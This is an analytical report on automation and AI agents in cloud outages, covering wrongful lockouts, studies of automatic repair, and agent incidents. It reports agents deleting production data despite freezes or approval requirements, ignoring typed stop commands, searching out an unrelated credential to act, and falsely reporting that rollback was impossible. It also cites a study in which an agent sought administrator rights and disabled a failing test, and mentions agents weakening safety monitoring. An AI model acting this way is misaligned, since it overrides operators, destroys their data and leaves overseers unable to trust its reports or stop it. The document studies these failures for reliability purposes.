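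Even an accurate detector will mostly suspend innocent customers if theft is rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts and thieves control 100 of them. Its detector catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand legitimate accounts. The company then suspends 99 stolen accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so roughly nine out of ten suspensions are mistakes. Having a person check each case first would take more than 180 hours of work at ten minutes per case, and thieves would keep their access until someone reviewed their cases.

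The argument for acting immediately is strongest when there are signs that someone is already misusing an account, and much weaker when the owner has missed a deadline. Idrassi and Donenfeld had not completed an identity check, which is not evidence that a criminal had taken over their accounts, and Microsoft could have given them longer to respond at little extra risk.

Companies can also choose how much to cut off. If Google had blocked new commands from Railway's account but left its servers running, most of Railway's customers might have noticed nothing in the 20 minutes before Google corrected the mistake. But an intruder's programs would have kept running too. Stopping every server is safer in a real attack, but it makes a false alarm far more damaging because the owner has to rebuild a working system from its parts.

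The time it took to undo each lockout depended heavily on whom the affected people could reach.

| Case | Route back | Time to regain access or control |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Urgent ticket and an account manager at Google | About 20 minutes; 8 hours for the service |
| VeraCrypt | Automated replies, then publicity | Nearly 3 months before Microsoft made contact |
| WireGuard | Ticket through another Microsoft service, then publicity | At least 2 weeks; 1 day after the publicity |
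| Cloudflare R2 | Colleagues with deeper access | 59 minutes |
| Azure Government | None for customers; Microsoft's engineers made the repair | 3 hours 9 minutes |
| GitHub | Its provider, Microsoft | 3 hours 45 minutes until machines began to return |
| Optus | Engineers restarting routers | About 12 hours |

Railway probably got its account back quickly because it was a large customer with a named contact at Google. Idrassi had no such contact. Appeals also fail when they depend on the access in dispute, as Donenfeld found when he tried to file a ticket. AWS customers had a similar problem in October 2025, when a fault in account data blocked them from the Support Center. A company can avoid this by putting the appeal process on a separate login and having people, not only programs, answer appeals.

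An appeal is of little use when nobody has decided to remove access. Azure Government's customers and GitHub, for example, had broken no rule and could only report the symptoms and wait for the provider to find its own fault. Emergency accounts might help a company whose automation has locked out its own staff, but they would not have helped Railway, because a provider that suspends a customer's whole account can suspend the emergency logins with it.

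## How often does automation hurt rather than help in an outage?

Automation caused or worsened the outages at Reddit, AWS and Optus, but these cases can't show how often it does harm. The closest we have to a count is Courtney Nash's 2024 study of public incident reports, which found that people usually had to step in. Companies that measured automatic repair on ordinary days found that it reduced interruptions. Both findings can be true because they cover different sets of events.

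### The VOID's study of 189 incidents

In a talk on IT Revolution's site, Nash explained that her source, the VOID database, holds anything from social media posts to full post-incident reviews. Her search terms, which included "self-healing", "retry storm" and "alerting", matched 459 reports. A first round of reading and labeling cut these to 189.

Nash used thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of text and then group the labels into broader themes. Four of her six labels marked incidents in which automation detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution. The fifth marked incidents in which people intervened by hand, and the sixth marked those with automation among the follow-up tasks. One incident could have several labels. Reddit's 2016 outage would probably get at least three, since the autoscaler contributed to it, engineers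 intervened, and Reddit then began building a new autoscaler.

People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation. The VOID (2024) listed ways automation had made matters worse, including retry storms, unexpected interactions with other components and interference with access to logs.

The 75% is not automation's failure rate, because an automatic alert is meant to call a person, and intervention after one can mean that the automation worked. Companies also have little reason to write about a fault that software fixed by itself, so the sample overrepresents incidents that needed people. On the other hand, a two-line status notice may leave out what engineers did, which would make the figure too low.

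An internal Microsoft study avoids some of these problems because it did not depend on what the company chose to publish. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. Monitoring detected 115 of them (74%) before customers reported a problem. The researchers also recorded the first action that worked in each incident.

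| First effective action | Incidents | How engineers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond monitoring | 75 | Manual decision |
| Urgent change to code or settings | 44 | Manual |
| More capacity | 15 | Manual |
| Restart, or moving work to healthy machines | 14 | Partly automated |
| Rerouting traffic | 7 | Partly automated |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | Manual decision |

Actions that were at least partly automated resolved only 21 of the 156 incidents. But 75 incidents needed no repair because the fault was brief or the system recovered on its own, though engineers still spent time on them. People therefore changed something in at most 81 incidents, or 52%. If deciding to wait also counts as intervention, they intervened in nearly all 156. A figure like the VOID's 75% depends heavily on how the researcher defines intervention.

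This study has a blind spot too. A fault that automation repaired before it became serious never entered the list of high-severity incidents.

### Measurements from working systems

Researchers have to count what happens on ordinary days to find out how much automatic repair helps. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports such a count for Narya, a system that predicts which of Azure's physical servers are about to fail and acts before they do.

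They describe a server for which nobody acted on such a prediction. On March 14, the prediction software gave the server, which was running 16 virtual machines, a 70% chance of failing. It crashed at 1:09 AM on March 16, when it was running 17. Azure's ordinary automation retried its checks, marked the server unhealthy and tried to restart it. It didn't recreate the virtual machines elsewhere until 2:23 AM, more than an hour after the crash. Technicians later suspected a faulty disk. If Azure had moved the virtual machines in the day and a half before the crash, their owners might have noticed almost nothing.

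Narya predicts server failures from signals such as disk errors, using a machine-learning model and rules written by engineers. It can then do nothing, stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect server, move the existing ones while they run, restart the server's software, or use service healing, the method that spread Azure's leap-day bug in 2012. To learn which action works best, Narya assigns actions to suspect servers at random and compares the results. A later version gradually uses the more successful actions more often but keeps trying the others in case conditions change.

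Levy and colleagues measured success by the number of interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year. For example, 1,000 virtual machines running for 73 days add up to 200 machine-years, so ten interruptions in that time would be a rate of five. Across nine experiments on different types of failure, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26%. Levy and colleagues calculated that the best possible choice of actions would have reduced them by 35%.

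Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the newer automation beat Azure's older automatic rules, but the experiments did not compare it with human operators. The older rules moved the virtual machines they could, waited seven days, forced the rest off the server and sent it for repair. Another limitation is that the measure counts a one-minute interruption the same as a ten-hour one. Microsoft chose it because long outages had become rare and frequent short ones annoyed customers, but it gives almost no weight to the rare long outage in which a repair system runs out of control. Levy and colleagues warned of that danger, writing that a badly designed decision engine "may do more harm than good".

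Azure has since built Narya's methods into a larger system, which has been running since 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it reduced reboots by more than 36%. For physical repairs, it sends technicians a diagnosis and places spare parts in advance. When it can't move a customer's virtual machine, it asks the customer to move it and may set a deadline. The 36% is harder to interpret than Narya's 26% because the announcement does not explain what Microsoft compared or over what period.

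*SIGMA* (2025) describes a system for training AI models on new hardware and compares its automated fault handling with the manual process it replaced. Operators used to detect a broken machine and file a ticket, then a second team checked the fault, removed the machine and repaired it. This took several days. Software now isolates the machine and restarts its work elsewhere immediately. It also opens the ticket, and the replacement must pass tests before it receives any work. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of large AI clusters, assumes that automatic repair fails more often than manual repair but is so much faster that it makes sense to try it first.

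Such measurements are scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) classified 1,794 studies from their abstracts. Among those on fault tolerance and recovery whose setting was clear, only 8.8% used production data or a production deployment. The true share may be higher, because the main search looked for titles with words such as "microservice" and "serverless" and would have missed Narya. Most of the other studies used simulations or test systems. One repair program in the review recovered 94.7% of faulty services on a test system. Laboratory results like this at least have a known number of attempts, because the researchers decide how many faults to create.

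The published successes are also a biased sample. Companies publish papers about repair systems that worked, often written by the engineers who built them. A company that tried such a system and turned it off has little reason to write about it.

### Outages in which automation did too little

Automation can also fail by not acting. On August 17, 2026, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak, and a component in its Central US data center did not scale up to match. The component was a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic. GitHub's automatic scaling policy monitored the service but not the sidecar's own limits, according to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. The sidecar could therefore run out of capacity without triggering scaling.

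Requests backed up until several load balancers reached their own limits, and logins began to fail across GitHub. Engineers moved some traffic to another data center and reduced retries. They then shut down the load-balancing software on the overloaded machines and blocked the requests that were causing retries, which brought broad and immediate recovery. Most services were working again about three hours after the trouble began. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes in all, mainly because a bug made client programs retry too often and flooded a service that Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, needs for access. (GitHub's later monthly report puts the total at 7 hours and 35 minutes.)

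The Microsoft failure was simpler. On March 6, 2026, part of Microsoft 365's content delivery network, which stores files close to users, became unavailable. Microsoft's *MO1245624* (2026), a notice to customers, explains that automatic failover should have sent traffic to another part of the network but did not. Some users in North America had trouble reaching Teams, SharePoint and the administrators' console for almost four hours. When Microsoft issued the notice, it was still investigating why the failover had not worked.

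A researcher would have to decide how to classify these outages. There is no sign that automation made the Microsoft outage worse, and customers were about as well off as they would have been without automatic failover. GitHub's outage belongs in two categories, because the scaling program did too little and the retries delayed recovery by doing too much.

GitHub's monthly report covers all five incidents that degraded its services in August, so this small sample doesn't depend on a single dramatic event. Retries slowed recovery in two of them. In three, GitHub's planned fixes included new or better automation, such as a circuit breaker that limits incoming work when a database shows signs of strain. GitHub had no such breaker on August 26, and engineers had to set the limits by hand while the database was overloaded. Five incidents at one fast-growing company can't establish a general pattern,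 but they show that a company can have problems with both too little automation and harmful automation in the same month.

### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

To calculate how often automation makes a fault worse, we need to know how many faults it handled and how many of those it made worse. Public reports give almost no information on the first and an incomplete count of the second. Successful repairs are mostly mentioned in passing in accounts of something else. In its report for May 2026, GitHub described an incident in which new virtual machines failed to start in one region, and mentioned in half a sentence that other regions had automatically picked up most of the requests. If they had picked up all of them, GitHub would probably have had no incident to report.

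Outage reports can make automation look less reliable than it is. Suppose a company's systems have 10,000 faults in a year and automation fixes 9,990 of them before customers notice. The other ten become outages, and the company publishes a report on each, along with reports on two outages unrelated to automation. Automation appears in ten of the 12 reports, and people had to step in every time. Someone reading them would see only the ten failures, even though automation fixed 99.9% of the faults.

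Suppose a second company has only 20 faults, and its automation fixes ten and fails on ten. It could publish the same 12 reports as the first company, so readers couldn't tell from the reports how often either company's automation works.

Even a complete log of repairs would not show how much harm the automation caused, because some of the ten outages would have happened without it. The company would also need to know what each fault would have done if the software had not intervened. Narya's random assignments allow a similar comparison for individual servers, but no company can repeat a worldwide outage with the automation switched off.

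People may also deserve some of the credit for days without outages. In Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash argued that the industry talks a lot about failures and too little about why things go well. She attributed those successes largely to experts. Her explanation is plausible, but the missing records make the experts' contribution as hard to measure as automation's.

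### Conclusions that don't need the rate

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that automatic repair can turn a small fault into a large one. Similar cases have occurred at several companies, so the problem isn't limited to one design. Narya's experiments show that well-chosen automatic repairs can reduce everyday interruptions. The evidence doesn't support turning off automatic repair in general, and it can't show which company's automation is safest or whether the problem is growing.

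Companies also need people who can take over, even if the automation rarely fails. The system that fixes 9,990 faults still leaves ten for its operators, who, as Bainbridge warned, will have had little practice.

Automation with a high success rate can still do more harm than good, because its failures can be much larger than the faults it fixes. Suppose the first company has 1,000 customers, each fault affects one of them, and automation saves that customer half an hour compared with a manual repair. Over the year, 9,990 repairs save 4,995 customer-hours. If one of the ten failures spreads to all 1,000 customers for five hours, they lose 5,000 customer-hours, which is more than the automation saved all year.

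With these numbers, the company would gain little by making its automation more accurate. Fixing nine of the ten remaining faults would save four and a half more hours if the one left unfixed were the one that spreads. Preventing any automatic action from reaching more than a tenth of customers would save 4,500 hours.

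## What have AI agents done to the systems they run?

Narya, Azure's system for preventing server failures, chooses from a short list of actions that engineers wrote in advance. An AI operations agent can read an alert, search logs and settings for the cause, and write its own commands. This makes it useful for faults nobody planned for, but it also means nobody has a complete list of what it might do. Most of the damage on record comes from agents that deleted something. Cases where a person tried and failed to stop an agent are much rarer.

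### How much agents may do on their own

AWS's Ops Agent, originally called DevOps Agent, was on general release by April 2026. InfoQ (2026) reported that it starts investigating when an alarm goes off, without waiting for a person. But it needs permission to change anything. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps for undoing it, and that "nothing runs until you approve". Google's assistant became more proactive in an update that Bachman and Envid (2026) announced in April, but according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist*, it "only acts with explicit user authorization".

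Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent can act with or without an administrator's approval, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*. In review mode, the agent might find that an application is slow because it is short of memory, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and wait for approval. In autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool within the permissions a customer grants. It also offers a read-only setting.

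Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents on live systems, but a new incident response plan defaults to autonomous mode. A company that accepts the defaults may give the agent more freedom than Microsoft advises. In an earlier version of the instructions, Microsoft made review mode the default and let customers set a limit for the whole agent that no single plan could exceed. That agent-wide setting now applies mainly to plans without a mode of their own.

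Microsoft also suggests watching the agent in review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the kinds of fix that people always approve. That is long enough to see how an agent handles common faults, but people will learn little about how it handles rare ones, such as the timing error that emptied DynamoDB's address record.

Companies are already using agents heavily for diagnosis. In an engineering group in Amazon's advertising business, nine teams gave their tickets to the AWS agent, which produced an analysis of the cause for an average of 86% of tickets. AWS reports that the average time to resolve a problem improved by 33%. These results are early, and AWS sells the agent. The group has also begun experimenting with other agents that use the analysis to release a fix on their own.

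Boris Tane proposed in 2026 that agents should answer alerts first, fix what they can, and call a person only for problems they have not seen before. He has founded a company based on the idea, though he expected that most teams would not adopt it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, points out that such agents would need permission to act without a person's approval.

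Microsoft plans a more modest role for agents after the Exchange Online outage of November 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, citing Reuters' reporting on internal memos, that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats while the data they needed was scattered over several tracking systems. Microsoft wants to end future global incidents within an hour, partly by using more agents to search data and help engineers find the cause. An agent in this role can waste time with bad advice, which could matter in a long outage, but the engineers keep control of the repair.

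Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions. Many users find that this defeats the purpose of using an agent, because it keeps stopping to wait for someone, and this creates pressure to require fewer approvals.

The best-documented incidents involved coding tools and a personal assistant. None is known to have involved the cloud companies' operations agents, but the incidents are still relevant because the agents in them could change live data or systems.

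### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds software from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing it in July 2025. The agent was working on the development version of his project, but it could also change the production database. Lemkin had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without a person's approval. It deleted the live data anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

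According to the agent, the deletion took seconds, so Lemkin had no chance to stop it. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked.

The Stack was unsympathetic, noting that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature, that Lemkin had not published his full instructions to the agent, and that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built trial project. These are fair points about the scale of the loss, but the agent's false answer could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it, because he would have given up on data he could restore. He told Fortune that he should have challenged it. An operator who relies on one agent both to do the work and to explain what happened has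 no independent check on either.

Nobody knows why the agent deleted the data. It wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and many news stories repeated this. The explanation is weak evidence because a language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. These changes suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it.

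### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS engineers reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, work on a problem without intervening. The tool deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times story summarized by The Decoder. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

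Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A repost of the story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also reports that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, although approval is normally required.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company has since required peer review for access to production. It did not explain in the rebuttal how engineers restored the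 service.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees said it involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer, and a senior employee called both outages small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so something may have happened on an internal system or elsewhere in Amazon.

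### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can run on their own computers to handle tasks such as email. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

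Yue noticed while it was happening. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 PM, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out older mail. Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended all its processes, according to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. At least one of the commands moved messages to the trash, where email services usually keep them for a while, so she could probably have restored many of them.

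Yue blamed the size of her real inbox. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a task grows too long, the software replaces the earlier text with a shorter version. This process, called compaction, dropped her instruction to wait. Her explanation is more credible than the agent's apology because it accounts for the agent's weeks of good behavior on a small inbox. It doesn't fully explain why the agent also failed to obey the later messages. Typed instructions are a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency, for reasons that go beyond compaction.

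### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its database with Railway, the hosting company that Google suspended by mistake in May 2026. In late April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

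The agent needed a credential to do this, so it searched for one and found a token, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production database in nine seconds. Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so the command deleted those too. The most recent separate backup was three months old. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

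PocketOS was down for about 30 hours, and its customers could not see their bookings. Crane at first reported that three months of reservations were gone, but the company got its data back two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Abdelwahab confirmed the recovery on Railway's blog and explained that Railway had treated the command like any other authenticated request. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, Tom's Hardware reported.

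The delay would probably have turned this disaster into a short interruption. Any of several other precautions, such as a token limited to its purpose, would also have prevented the disaster. Separate backups would have made Crane less dependent on Railway for the recovery, though they would not have stopped the deletion.

### Later cases in 2026

In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to the Russian news report *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions. Backups restored only part of the data.

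In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and TechRadar put the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work (*AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*). These are press accounts, and there is no published technical report to check them against.

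Several incidents in the summer of 2026 attracted more attention but concern a different problem, containment. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot that got out of test environments or into other organizations' systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a test. Researchers were testing these models, and nobody had put the models in charge of the systems they entered, so the incidents provide little evidence about what happens when an operator and an agent both work on the same fault.

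Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the best available count, found 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it benefits from a high number. Also, as with other automation, a count of failures can't show how often agents fail.

### The November 2026 outages that agents did not cause

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA). AI contributed to these outages, but the known link is through people hurrying to repair software. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, explains that AI models now find security flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. A spokesperson for the office of Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, linked both the NSA and the bank outages to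 badly installed patches (software fixes).

Bank of America had 3,000 of its own employees and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while the teams wait. He regards the disruption as a phase companies have to go through, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, blames it on poor implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects.

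It is unclear how much the AI tools influenced those decisions. They may have overstated the severity of some flaws or recommended too many changes at once. But no public evidence shows an agent installing the patches that failed, so these outages belong with others caused by bad changes that engineers made under pressure. The Exchange Online outage happened in the same month, and Microsoft traced it to a Windows defect.

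### Is the agent at fault, or its permissions?

Amazon's argument that permissions were to blame is partly right, because an agent that cannot delete a live system will not delete it, however poor its judgment. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but how often it does damage also depends on its choices, which Amazon's comparison with manual changes ignores. An engineer with the same excessive access could have deleted the environment in China, but it is unclear whether an engineer would have chosen to do so to fix a problem in it. Nobody has published figures comparing how often engineers and agents make such choices.

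The word "misconfigured" also suggests one person's mistake. If Amazon's employees are right that AI tools routinely got an operator's permissions, the broad access came from a policy. Companies give operators broad permissions partly because they trust operators to know when not to use them. Giving an agent the same permissions assumes it has the same restraint.

The PocketOS incident is harder to explain as a mistake in settings alone. Nobody gave the agent the token for this task. The agent searched for it, found it in a file where Crane's company had left it, and used it on a guess. Railway had also given the token too many permissions. Crane blamed both vendors and an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. His company also deserves some of the blame, for the exposed token and the old backup.

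After these incidents, companies mostly changed how access and recovery work. Replit separated its databases, Amazon required a second person, and Railway added a delay. These changes are sensible whoever was at fault, because engineers can test a permission or a delay in an afternoon, but no test can show that an agent will never misjudge a situation again. AWS is trying to make agents' behavior easier to verify with Greenlight, a service it previewed in December 2026. According to Wheatley, customers define rules for an agent, and the service uses mathematical proof to check that the agent cannot break them.

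### Which of these were lockouts?

A destructive mistake can be worse than a lockout, but it calls for different precautions. If an agent deletes a database, the operators can still log in and give commands, and they need a good copy of the data. That copy is not enough when an agent keeps them from stopping or correcting it.

| Case | Agent's access | What people recovered | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
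| Replit | Live database, despite a freeze | The data, through a rollback | Destructive mistake, then false advice that could have blocked the repair |
| Kiro | An engineer's permissions | The service, reportedly after 13 hours | Destructive mistake |
| OpenClaw | Yue's email account | Probably much of the mail | Short lockout, closest to blocked repair |
| PocketOS | A token the agent found | The data, after two days | Destructive mistake |
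| Claude Opus 5 database | Unrestricted | Part of the data | Destructive mistake |
| Swedish television season | Production server | Reportedly not the finished edit | Destructive mistake |

The OpenClaw incident is the only clear lockout. Yue knew the agent had to be stopped and had the authority to stop it, but she could not do so from her phone. Like Facebook's engineers in 2021, she had to go to the machine. Her lockout lasted minutes because the machine was nearby and she could get into it.

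At Replit, the repair tool worked throughout, and Lemkin was blocked only while he believed the agent's claim that the repair was impossible. That makes this a borderline case, but it is still a new way for a repair to fail. Cloudflare's engineers misread their error rates in 2025, but no program told them that the correct fix was impossible.

No agent in these cases undid an operator's correction or revoked a person's access. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which people rely on to notice when an agent needs to be stopped.

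No public case described here shows an agent working against people who were trying to end an outage. The Kiro case is the closest in setting because the agent was reportedly repairing a live service, but neither the employees nor Amazon described a struggle for control. Yue did struggle with her agent, but over an inbox that was working normally. In August 2026, Hochstein wrote of such a struggle during an outage as something still to come. The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, because companies may not disclose these incidents on their own. Even Amazon's statement on Kiro was a reply to a newspaper story based on what employees had disclosed. There has also been little time for such a case to occur, since few agents have long had the authority to repair production systems without approval.

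## Which failure patterns carry over to AI agents?

There is no clear public case of an AI agent working against its operators during an outage, so the best available evidence comes from earlier lockouts and from tests of agents on simulated systems. Most of the lockouts at Reddit, AWS, OpenAI and elsewhere fit one or more of six patterns, all of which could also occur when an agent gives the commands instead of a fixed rule.

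| Pattern | Mechanism | Earlier case | Likely form in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual changes treated as errors | A program compares the system with a stored target and reverses any difference | Puppet at Reddit, 2016 | The agent finds a setting that doesn't match the documentation and "corrects" an engineer's temporary fix |
| Action on stale or partial data | A program acts on information that is out of date or covers only part of the system | AWS health checks, 2025 | The agent checks a server early in a long task and restarts it after an engineer has already repaired it |
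| Repairs that add load | Failed repairs use up the capacity that recovery needs | AWS storage copying, 2011 | Several agents search logs, restart services and retry on a system that is already overloaded |
| Repair tools that depend on the broken system | The fault also disables the route to the fix | OpenAI's control plane, 2024 | The agent, or the control for stopping it, needs the failed network or login system |
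| Protective rules that cut off their owners | A security measure classes legitimate use as a threat | Railway's suspension, 2026 | A security agent takes an engineer's emergency commands for an attack and suspends the account |
| Several controllers without an agreed order of authority | Each controller works correctly but overwrites the others' changes | AWS's DNS programs, 2025 | An agent and an engineer, or two agents, make conflicting repairs |

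The last column contains predictions, some more certain than others. Agents will almost certainly add load and depend on broken systems at times, because a better model doesn't provide more capacity or a second network. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that agents investigating simulated outages ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. These commands are harmless on a healthy system, but during OpenAI's 2024 outage every one would have gone to a control plane that was too busy to respond.

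The risk of wrongful suspensions depends on whether a company lets its agent remove people's access. Conflicts over authority are likely wherever an agent and an engineer can both change a system. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) warns that unclear authority between them can delay a repair or produce contradictory actions, and notes that researchers have rarely studied how people override an agent's decisions.

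### How an agent differs from a fixed rule

#### Finding another route

A fixed program that can't finish its task usually stops or repeats itself. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the programs that managed DynamoDB's address record were stuck until engineers repaired the record by hand. An agent might have found another way to restore it and shortened the outage.

An AI agent may treat an operator's restriction like any other obstacle. An engineer who turns off an ordinary program in the right settings file can expect it to stay off, but an agent that loses a permission may look for another, much as the PocketOS agent searched for a token. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash that had to fix a bug in a folder it could not change. Within five steps it had enough evidence to conclude that only a person could restore access.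 It then tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, and it disabled the failing test. This persistence raises the risk of lockouts unless operators can stop the agent in a way it cannot get around.

#### Explaining and being told

Operators can give an agent information that a simple rule cannot use. The online shop's program could not tell a deliberate shutdown from a crash, but an agent could read a message saying the shutdown was deliberate. An agent can also announce what it is changing and why, so engineers don't have to hunt for the program that is undoing their work. Both abilities should make such reversals less common.

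An instruction is weaker protection than a setting because an agent can lose it, as OpenClaw did. People can also tell an agent something false. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which someone wrongly accuses an agent of a mistake. In one task, an agent that believes the accusation restores an older, defective version of the software. In another, it deletes a valid reminder, then publishes a false cancellation. Engineers are often wrong early in an outage, as Cloudflare's were when they suspected an attack, so an agent that accepts every correction could damage parts that still work.

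#### Misreporting

A fixed program's log normally records what the program did. An agent can also write a summary, which may be false. Replit's agent, for example, said a rollback would not work, but the rollback succeeded. False summaries like this raise the risk of lockout. Engineers can check them against a separate record of the agent's commands, but they may not have time.

#### Unpredictability

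Engineers can read a rule and predict what it will do, at least in simple cases, but they can't reliably do this with an agent. Changing the model can turn a helpful agent into a harmful one. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same repair method with two models on simulated online services. Compared with taking no action, the method increased users' failed or slow requests by about 50% with Kimi K2.5 and reduced them by about 6% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

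AI agents are less predictable than fixed rules, but operators have little assurance that different agents will make different mistakes. All the agents that Clark and colleagues tested tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the outage. Agents that share a weakness like this could fail together, as the identical rules in Optus's routers did.

### Two forecasts for agents on call

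In August 2026, two engineers published opposite views of what happens when companies let agents answer alerts. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that companies set their alerts to go off only for serious problems because each alert may wake an engineer. If an agent can investigate an alert for almost nothing, a company can monitor far more and catch small problems, such as a 3% slowdown, before they become outages. When the agent does have to call an engineer, it has already gathered the evidence.

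Hochstein agrees that agents will fix many incidents, but his argument is about the ones they can't fix. He treats operations as a control problem and cites Ashby's law, the principle that a controller must be complex enough to match the range of situations it handles. Agents are complex enough to handle many kinds of faults, but people find complex controllers hard to understand. He thinks better models will make this worse because their behavior will become more complex without becoming more human.

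His scenario begins with a fault too difficult for the agent to fix. The agent tries anyway and makes the outage worse. An engineer joins only after several failed attempts, and has to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed. The agent may still be attempting repairs, which the engineer then has to counteract.

The engineer may also be out of practice. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) extends Bainbridge's warning about lost skills to agents. After the 2025 AWS outage, in which engineers had to turn off automatic failover, Surfing Complexity argued that companies need both off switches for such automation and people experienced enough to know when to use them.

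Tane and Hochstein disagree only about agents that are allowed to change a live system without approval. Tane's plan includes such agents, but it also has agents deliver many of their fixes as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an engineer can accept or reject. An agent that can only propose changes can't undo anyone's work, so it doesn't pose the danger Hochstein describes. When an agent can change the system without approval, the outcome depends on whether it recognizes that it is stuck before it does more damage.

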